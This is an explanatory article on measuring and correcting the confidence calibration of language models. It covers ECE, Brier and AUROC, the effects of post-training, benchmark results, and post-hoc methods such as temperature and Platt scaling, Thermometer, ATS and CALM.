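# Methods for calibrating language model confidence, compared with activation steering

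## Confidence, accuracy and how the gap is measured

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is calibrated when the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Meteorologists and psychologists developed the idea decades ago to judge human forecasters, and the psychologists found that people are mostly overconfident. Most language models are too. Calibration matters because people and software act on the confidence a model reports. A hospital or a software firm can use that number to send shaky answers to a human reviewer, but only if it is lower for those answers than for solid ones, which it isn't when the model reports 95% for everything.

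Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the gap. The one that takes the least work leaves the model unchanged and corrects its stated confidence afterwards, using questions with known answers. Another changes the prompt, or asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. Developers can also train the model further, either on examples that pair answers with sensible confidence numbers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for what it writes. Activation steering adds a chosen vector of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, to make its statements more or less confident, without changing the prompt or the trained model. Each method reflects a different guess about what causes the gap. If the confidence number is merely on the wrong scale, correcting it afterwards should be enough. If the model has good information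 about its own errors but fails to state it, steering or retraining should help it do so.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them based on the surrounding text. The lists at each stage are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts them into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), token k with logit z_k gets the probability exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The model picks the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

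Billions of adjustable weights determine what each layer does. Developers first set them by pretraining the model on a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that adjusts the weights on chosen examples. Post-training means everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, that turns a base model into the product people use.

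### Three numbers for one answer

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". There are at least three ways to measure the model's confidence in that answer, and they can give different results.

The first is token-probability confidence, the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. This can understate the model's confidence in an answer, because every possible phrasing takes a share of the probability. A model might assign only 35% to "Canberra" because it could also have written "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses Paris to make the same point. Token probabilities therefore work best on multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer.

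Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem of phrasing. A researcher asks the model the same question twenty times, sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, and groups the answers by meaning. If twelve answers are Canberra, however they are worded, and eight are Sydney, agreement on Canberra is 60%.

Then there is stated confidence: the user asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "95%". Papers call this verbalized confidence.

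All three figures describe the same answer from the same model, and none is a measurement error. The 35% is the chance of one exact wording, and the 60% is how often the model answers Canberra in any wording. The model generates the 95% token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to match the other two. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the signals as not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Its list of signals also includes behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer.

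People often choose a signal based on the access they have, and many commercial providers do not expose token probabilities. Measuring agreement requires only the answers themselves, but twenty answers cost twenty times as much as one. Stated confidence needs only an extra line in the prompt and works with any model, so most measurements of commercial systems rely on it. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) notes that some authors use "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably. The paper itself uses "confidence" for how sure a model is that its output is correct, and "uncertainty" for how much that confidence fluctuates over many trials.

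### Scoring a forecaster

Write c for the confidence attached to an answer, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated when, for every confidence level p that it uses,

P(z = 1 | c = p) = p.

With a finite number of questions nobody can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

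ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of all answers. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy lie ten percentage points apart on average. The value shifts with the number of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, warn, and the absolute value hides the direction of the error, so studies often report average confidence minus average accuracy as well. A positive difference means overconfidence.

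The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × sum over answers i of (c_i − z_i)².

Lower Brier scores are better, and zero is perfect. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

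AUROC instead measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

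Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 hard questions correctly and assigns 80% confidence to every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.20, so ECE is 0.60. Each of the 20 right answers contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier score and each of the 80 wrong ones contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.52. If the same model instead assigns 20% to every answer, the Brier score drops to 0.16 and ECE drops to zero, which is perfect calibration by the usual measure. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because every answer has the same confidence, so a user still can't tell which 20 answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states the general result that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE and no power to separate right answers from wrong ones.

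A standard way of splitting the Brier score shows what happened. Group the answers by the exact confidence the model gave. In group k let the confidence be c_k, the accuracy a_k and the number of answers n_k, and let a be the accuracy over the whole test. Within a group the mean squared error is (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k), the squared gap plus the spread of the outcomes themselves. Averaged over the groups, this becomes

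Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, with

- reliability = sum over k of (n_k / N) × (c_k − a_k)²,
- resolution = sum over k of (n_k / N) × (a_k − a)²,
- uncertainty = a(1 − a).

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is large when the model's confidence numbers separate its answers into groups with very different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many questions the model gets right, so changing the confidence numbers doesn't affect it. For the model that always says 80%, reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0.36 − 0 + 0.16. For the one that always says 20%, it is 0 − 0 + 0.16. Switching from 80% to 20% removes the reliability error but adds no resolution, because a constant confidence doesn't separate the answers into groups.

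Two more invented forecasters rate the same 100 answers. Both put 20 answers in a high-confidence group, where 14 are right, and 80 in a low-confidence group, where 6 are right. One assigns 70% confidence to the high group and 7.5% to the low group, while the other assigns 95% and 60%.

| What the model says | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 20% every time | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
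| 70% or 7.5% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 95% or 60% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

The model in the last row is more useful than the one that always says 20%, even though its ECE and Brier score are much worse. Anyone with a set of marked answers can replace its 95% with 70% and its 60% with 7.5%, which turns it into the model in the third row. No such replacement would improve the model that always says 20%. A method that lowers ECE may therefore have taught the model to recognise its errors, or may only have moved every number down towards the average accuracy, and ECE alone cannot distinguish the two.

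Reporting 20% confidence every time is also calibrated only on tests where the model gets 20% of the answers right. On an easier set where the model gets 60% right, it has an ECE of 0.40. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) cite this dependence on the test as one objection to using calibration as the main criterion. They also found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. A common remedy that reduced calibration error left these logical inconsistencies unchanged.

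These scores can also be used to compare the confidence signals themselves, with mixed results. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared stated confidence with agreement over 20 repetitions of each case. For Gemini 3 Pro, the majority answer's share of the votes had a lower ECE than the average stated confidence (0.168 against 0.216). For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the vote share had the higher ECE (0.304 against 0.284). The confidence intervals overlap so widely that neither ranking is secure. The comparison also depends on how confidence is asked for and read. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers fixed and changed how they measured the scores, and this reversed the ranking of stated and token-probability confidence in 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset.

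### What training does to calibration

Base models have good reason to be calibrated, at least token by token, because of how they are pretrained. At each step, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, so a model that systematically overstates its probabilities raises its expected loss. Early evidence was consistent with this. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues as finding that models give higher confidence to correct answers, though imperfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, among other evidence, for the view that base models are typically calibrated on the next token.

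That leaves open whether a model is calibrated about the meaning of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to predict strings, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration over meanings can emerge anyway. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from all the strings that express the leading meaning whenever that meaning has 70%. Pretraining reduces loss, so the model should already have learned this edit if it is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no edit of this kind can reduce its loss. Extending the argument to real models requires assuming that pretraining leaves no easy improvement unused,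 an assumption with partial theoretical support.

The argument holds only if the model can make the edit, which requires it to predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers will divide among the possible meanings. That is plausible for a trivia question but not for a long calculation, because there the model arrives at its answer only by working through the steps.

The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no prediction for models after reinforcement learning or for models that reason in writing before they answer (chain of thought). To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the question as correct if that group was right. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, prompt style and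 dataset, on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

Rewarding right answers can have that effect because it encourages a model to repeat its best guess. Say that guess is right 60% of the time on some type of question. The model collects the most reward by giving it every time, which raises agreement to 100% but leaves accuracy at 60%. Reward models that favour confident wording may also contribute. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B comes close to isolating the training stage responsible. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated. The version with a further round of direct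 preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs, was markedly miscalibrated. The first two were trained mainly with cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, whereas preference optimisation does not use one.

Chain of thought disrupted calibration in mathematics, making base models underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but only a small plurality of samples gave it, so agreement among samples understated how likely it was to be right.

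The results above concern agreement among samples. Stated confidence is a separate matter, since base models have had no particular training in reporting a number. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence across 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Calibration was again worse in the instruction-tuned models, with an average ECE of 0.287, against 0.191 for their base counterparts. However, the base models saw two worked examples in the prompt while the tuned ones received formatting instructions, and prompt wording alone can change stated confidence. Still, two different signals got worse after post-training in studies with different methods, so measurement alone is unlikely to explain the result.

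### How large the gap is now

The worst figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Models give an answer and state their confidence, and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists accuracy alongside root-mean-square calibration error. This variant of ECE squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. It gives large gaps more weight, so it is never smaller than ECE on the same bins. The leading model has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 points. Of the seven models above 40% accuracy, six have a published calibration error, ranging from 20 to 51 points.

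Each model can be compared with a forecaster that has the same accuracy and error but claims the same confidence on every question. That confidence is the model's accuracy plus its error, which is only an upper limit on the model's average confidence, so the comparison is rough. The leader matches a forecaster that always claims 94%. Two models just below it have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their errors of 20 and 51 correspond to constant claims of about 67% and 97%. When the test came out, errors above 80 went with accuracies below 10%, which also corresponds to a claim of around 90%. By this estimate, most of the improvement at the top has come from more right answers and rather little from lower confidence, except in the model with an error of 20.

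Two features of the test probably make the gap look worse than it is. Questions were included only if several leading models of the time got them wrong, which excludes cases where those models were confident and right. Some of the answer key may also be wrong, and a correct answer marked wrong counts as overconfidence. The wiki entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an outside investigation that estimated around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were doubtful.

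A different test gave much more favourable results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 commercial models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from famous books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, which is the uncertainty term, 0.25 × 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367, and five of the fifteen models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence.

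A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, close to the best models' scores but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so claiming 82.7% confidence on every question would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual confidence numbers lowered that by 0.040. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, for which constant confidence would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's actual confidence numbers lowered that by 0.103. The model knew more of the answers, while the volunteer was better at telling which answers were right. One volunteer proves little about people in general, but the example shows why a Brier score shouldn't be read as a measure of calibration when accuracy differs.

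Claude Opus 4.6's measured calibration also depends heavily on the test. The model was, if anything, underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was 46 points at 34.4% accuracy, according to the same wiki entry. Scale Labs describes the models as systematically overconfident on that test.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect in a preregistered study of 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Across all question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. That nine-point gap combines overconfidence on hard logic puzzles from the law-school admission test with underconfidence on easy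 science trivia and reading comprehension. The simplest explanation, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that stated confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. In the extreme case, a model that always states 80% confidence is 60 points too high on a test where it gets 20% right and 15 points too low on one where it gets 95% right.

Michael and colleagues varied only the difficulty of the task by having models guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the real probabilities from United States life tables. For the one-year margin, the models claimed 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were much better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE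 of 0.037 against 0.150. The reasoning models were also mostly the stronger ones, so reasoning may not be the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chain of thought damages calibration, but they measured agreement among samples rather than stated confidence, so the two results need not conflict.

Averages of this kind reveal little about whether the confidence score for a particular answer means anything. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely stated confidence follows token-probability confidence. When they averaged each combination of task, model and prompt into a single point, the two correlated at 0.48. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. They do not treat token probabilities as the truth, and part of the weak correlation comes from how little the two measures vary. Instruction-tuned models often have token probabilities close to 1 and stated scores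 bunched near the top of the scale, which limits how strongly the two can correlate. But the bunching is itself a problem, because a model that gives 9 out of 10 for nearly everything is close to a constant forecaster, and its AUROC will be close to a constant forecaster's.

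## Temperature scaling and other corrections to the score

The least invasive way to fix a miscalibrated score is to keep the score but change the probability it stands for. In the example above, replacing claims of 95% and 60% with 70% and 7.5% corrected the forecaster without any knowledge of how it worked.

The same kind of repair should often work for language models. Base models mostly start out with calibrated probabilities, and post-training pushes those probabilities towards the extremes. If it pushes about equally hard on every question, the scores still rank the answers properly and only their scale is wrong. A small set of marked answers, called a calibration set, is then enough to measure and undo the distortion. This requires no retraining and leaves the model's answers unchanged. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) tested such a correction on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a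 chat model from Meta, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Fitting one number per subject lowered the average ECE from 0.260 to 0.062. They consider this the best result such a correction could reach, since it used labelled questions from the subject being tested.

### Temperature scaling

That one number is a temperature. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

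p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model assigns logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 to the four options of a question. At T = 1, the uncorrected model, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 65.7, so the top option gets a probability of 54.6 / 65.7 = 0.83. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top option's probability falls to 7.4 / 12.8 = 0.58.

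| T | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Option A comes first in every row because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction applying a linear function to the logits that always preserves their order. Users of language models may know temperature as the setting that makes generated text more or less varied. The formula is the same, but here it changes only the reported confidence, not the generated text.

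To find T, a developer runs the model on n labelled questions and picks the value that gives the lowest average log loss,

L(T) = −(1/n) × sum over questions i of log p_{y_i}(T),

where y_i is the correct option for question i. Log loss is the same penalty that pretraining uses, and it is a proper scoring rule. For the logits above, going from T = 1 to T = 2 adds 0.36 to the loss if A is correct and takes off 0.64 if B is. If those were the only two outcomes, the higher temperature would pay off whenever A was correct less than 64% of the time. If all four options were correct as often as the row for T = 2 indicates, the loss would be lowest at exactly T = 2.

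The best T is easy to find because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single lowest point as long as the model gets at least one calibration question wrong. At that point, the average loss equals the expected loss if the corrected probabilities were true. If the model gets every calibration question right, though, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the corrected confidence approaches 100% on every question. This is a risk with tiny samples, since a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly. One remedy is to forbid values of T below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.

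Temperature scaling doesn't strictly need logits either. Taking the logarithm of the model's probabilities and dividing that by T gives exactly the same result.

### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

The other standard corrections take one confidence score per answer and estimate how often answers with that score are right. They work with any kind of score, including stated confidence.

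Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, first converts the score c to log-odds, s = log(c / (1 − c)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. It then fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b))).

With b = 0 and a = 1/T, this is temperature scaling for two outcomes, right and wrong. For the forecaster that claims 95% or 60%, a slope of a = 1.32 and an intercept of b = −3.05 change the 95% to 70% and the 60% to 7.5%.

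Histogram binning corrects scores without assuming a particular curve. It sorts the calibration answers into bins by score, computes the share of right answers in each bin, and reports that share as the confidence for every future answer in the same bin. If calibration answers scored between 80% and 90% were right 55% of the time, future answers in that range get a corrected confidence of 55%. By chance, a higher bin can end up with a lower corrected confidence than the bin below it.

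Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never goes down as the score rises. It merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group was right less often. Suppose equal numbers of answers with scores of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% were right 50%, 40%, 70% and 65% of the time. Isotonic regression merges the first two groups and gives both their average, 45%. It also merges the last two, which both get 67.5%.

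More flexible methods need more labelled answers. An accuracy of about 70% estimated from n answers has a standard error of the square root of 0.21/n, which is five percentage points at n = 84. Platt scaling uses all the answers to fit two numbers, so around a hundred can be enough to estimate the overall level to that precision. Estimating the slope may take more if the model gives nearly the same score every time. For the same precision, histogram binning needs roughly 84 answers in each bin, or 840 for ten bins if the scores are spread evenly. Model scores tend to bunch near the top, so the lower bins fill slowly. Isotonic regression also learns the shape of the curve from the data, so the number of answers it needs is closer to that for binning than for Platt scaling.

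Temperature scaling needs the least labelled data. Shen and colleagues compared temperatures fitted on various numbers of labelled questions with temperatures that their own method predicted without labels from the subject being tested. The fitted temperatures were worse than the predicted ones when there were fewer than about 30 labelled questions, and better when there were more.

### Limits that more data cannot remove

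Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to its answers on capital cities and on long multiplications, but gets 90% of the capitals right and only 30% of the multiplications. A correction that receives only the score must give both kinds of answer the same new confidence. With equal numbers of each, the best choice is 60%, which makes ECE zero but leaves every answer's confidence 30 points away from the accuracy of its kind. The Brier score is then 0.24, compared with 0.15 if capitals were given 90% and multiplications 30%. More labelled answers wouldn't close this gap, because the correction would still receive only the score.

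Relabelling can merge groups of answers but never divide one, so in terms of the Brier split in the previous section, it can improve reliability but can't add resolution. Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling over several options is a partial exception, because it uses all the logits and not just the top probability. A question with logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.71, and one with logits of 5, 4.2, −5 and −5 has a top probability of 0.69. At T = 2 these become 0.48 and 0.59, reversing their order. Such reversals can slightly raise or lower AUROC.

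The other limit applies to temperature scaling when the only input is a single stated number. Dividing the log-odds by T can't change their sign, so a claim above 50% stays above 50%. A stated 90% becomes 75% at T = 2 and 55% at T = 10. If the model is right 30% of the time when it states 90%, no temperature will lower the claim to 30%. Platt scaling can, because its intercept shifts all the log-odds down.

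The forecaster with claims of 95% and 60% is a hard case for temperature scaling. Its 60% claims need to drop to 7.5%, but temperature scaling can't take them below 50%. Log loss is lowest when T is infinite, which sets every claim to 50% and erases the useful difference between the two groups. This improves the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.25, but Platt scaling on the same answers reaches 0.10. With a full set of logits over four options, the lower limit is 25%, which is much less of a problem. The 50% limit matters most for stated confidence on tests like Humanity's Last Exam, where most models get fewer than half the questions right but state much higher confidence.

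### Temperatures that depend on the input

If the distortion differs between questions about capitals and questions about multiplication, the correction needs to depend on the kind of question. Two methods from 2024 do this by predicting the temperature from the model's activations.

Thermometer, the method of Shen and colleagues, predicts one temperature for each task. A small added network takes the model's last-layer activations for a question and outputs a positive number, and the average over many questions is the temperature. The researchers train this network on labelled tasks by lowering the log loss on each, with a mild penalty against extreme temperatures. The language model doesn't change. For a new task, the network needs only questions without answers.

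On MMLU, the network was trained on 56 subjects and tested on the remaining one, for each subject in turn. Average ECE fell from 0.260 to 0.078, close to the 0.062 achieved with labels from the test subject. A single temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects reduced it to 0.119, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the network. On 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied collection, Thermometer and the shared temperature calibrated the same model about equally well. Thermometer slows the model by only about 0.5%, and a version trained with the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models of the same family.

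They also tried giving each question its own temperature, which worked slightly worse than using the average temperature for the task. The network may therefore have learned how overconfident the model is in a subject more than which answers within the subject are wrong. Knowing the model's overconfidence in a subject helps with calibration but does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on a single exam.

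In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for every token. They argue that only a few tokens in a text carry facts or answers, so a temperature fitted to whole texts mostly reflects the other tokens and leaves the answers overconfident. Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS) adds one transformer layer of the same kind as the model's own. This layer takes the final activations and outputs one scaling factor per token. The same factor applies to all the logits for that token, so the ranking of possible next tokens stays the same.

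Where the model's most likely token matches the reference text, the training loss for this layer rewards a higher probability for that token. Where it doesn't match, the loss pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. A setting α between 0 and 1 determines how much the second case counts. Xie and colleagues trained the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions with answers, and tested it on MMLU and on two sets of free-form questions, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For free-form answers, they used the average token probability as the confidence.

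The table gives their results for three chat models from 2023. The last column, calculated here from the accuracy they report, is the Brier score of a forecaster whose confidence always equals the model's overall accuracy.

| Model and test | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, one temperature | ECE, ATS | Brier, ATS | Brier, constant claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.249 |
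| Llama-2-7b, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.217 | 0.242 |
| Llama-2-7b, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| Qwen-7b, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0.190 | 0.245 |
| Qwen-7b, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Qwen-7b, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Llama-2-13b, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.211 | 0.249 |
| Llama-2-13b, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
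| Llama-2-13b, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.233 |

ATS had a lower ECE than single-temperature scaling in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. But in four of them, including all three on TruthfulQA, its Brier score was worse than it would have been if the model's average accuracy had been used as the confidence for every answer.

The comparison also overstates what per-token temperatures contribute, because the single temperature was fitted with ordinary log loss and the ATS layer was not. When Xie and colleagues trained the ATS layer with ordinary log loss too, its ECE for Llama-2-7b on MMLU was 0.226, compared with 0.125 under their own loss. Adapting to the input therefore accounted for roughly 0.04 of the improvement over the single temperature, and the new loss for 0.10. The new loss is based on the assumption that models are overconfident, and α partly determines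 how much confidence it removes. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, but at 0.6 the results on TriviaQA began to get worse.

### A correction built into fine-tuning

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, doubt that a fixed model has one good temperature. The best temperature for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lowered its confidence on multiple-choice exam questions (T = 2.18) but raised it on Alpaca, a set of general instructions (T = 0.53). They therefore change the model during fine-tuning so that a single adjustment suits more kinds of question.

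The method, called CALM, replaces T with a scale τ_y and an offset l_y for each token y in the vocabulary, so the logit z_y becomes z_y / τ_y + l_y. Training involves two nested problems, which the paper calls bilevel optimisation. The inner problem is to find model weights that lower the ordinary log loss on training examples, using the adjusted logits. The outer problem is to find scales and offsets that raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out questions, where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across tokens. The weights must also stay close to the best ones for the inner problem.

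Solving this exactly would take second derivatives over billions of weights. CALM approximates the solution by running 20 ordinary training steps to estimate how low the inner loss could go. It then updates the weights, scales and offsets together, in a direction that raises entropy while closing the remaining gap in the loss.

Raising entropy moves an overconfident model towards underconfidence, and it may pass through a point where confidence matches accuracy. The entropy objective uses no labels and does not identify that point. Jin and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the lowest ECE among runs that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, so the result still depended on labelled answers.

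When the calibration questions resembled the test questions, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models tested (0.022 to 0.059, against 0.038 to 0.253). When both methods learned only from Alpaca and the test was multiple-choice, CALM had the lower ECE on three of the four. Its largest improvement was on Mistral-7B, where ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082 in a single run, but that run was lucky. The average over three random seeds was 0.149, with a standard deviation of 0.121. Accuracy on Mistral-7B also dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Vicuna-7B and OLMo-2-7B hardly varied between seeds, but the improvements were only about 0.02.

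CALM took about two hours on one A100 graphics processor and used 38 gigabytes of its memory, while temperature scaling took less than a minute. For someone with labelled questions of the right kind, these results give little reason to prefer CALM.

### Applying temperature to stated probabilities

Temperature scaling was designed for logits, but a model that states "0.9" has given a probability. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when people treat stated probabilities as logits. They asked Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral to label short texts and state a probability for each possible label, such as 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative".

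Logits can take any value, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so putting these probabilities straight into softmax(p/T) at T = 1 flattens the distribution. Complete certainty between two labels, [0, 1], becomes [0.27, 0.73]. With 60 labels, the one with a stated probability of 1 gets 4.4%. The fitted temperature then has to be far below 1 to compensate, even when the model was overconfident and should have needed a value above 1. Wang and colleagues recommend taking logarithms of the probabilities first and dividing those by T, which works because, as explained earlier, log-probabilities serve as well as logits.

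Wang and colleagues' own results mostly go against this advice. With logarithms, the average ECE over three datasets was 4.5 percentage points for Claude 2, 4.1 for Claude 3 and 5.6 for Mixtral. Without logarithms, it was 3.3, 2.6 and 5.9, and the log loss was lower for all three models. They acknowledge the lower calibration errors but maintain that leaving out the logarithms is incorrect.

A likely explanation is that the two versions treat a stated probability of zero differently. Models often give 0.0 to labels they consider unlikely. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Wang and colleagues add a billionth first, and a label with that probability adds about 21 to the log loss if it is correct. In the version without logarithms, at a typical fitted T of 0.2, a label with a stated zero still gets 1/148 of the probability of a label with a stated 1, so the penalty is much smaller. Both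 versions are one-parameter curves, and either can fit the data better. Without logarithms, though, T is hard to interpret, because a value below 1 no longer means that the model was underconfident.

Stated probabilities have other defects that temperature scaling cannot fix. Without further instructions, the models mostly used eleven values, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, so many answers shared the same score. Asking Claude 3 for two decimals spread the scores out but also changed some of them drastically. For two film reviews, the stated probability that the review was positive dropped from 0.9 to 0.15. Mixtral's probabilities often didn't add up to 1, and on the dataset with 60 labels they added up to 1 only 58% of the time.

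### What the corrections require in practice

All of these methods need a score to correct, and the available score depends on the provider and often on the particular model. Wang and colleagues used their three models through Amazon's Bedrock service and treated them as closed systems that returned only text. With text alone, a user can correct stated confidence or agreement among samples, but can't apply temperature scaling to logits, Thermometer or ATS. Thermometer and ATS also need activations, which in practice means a model whose weights the user can download. Ordinary temperature scaling doesn't need activations, and for a multiple-choice question it can work with an interface that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, provided that all the answer letters are among them.

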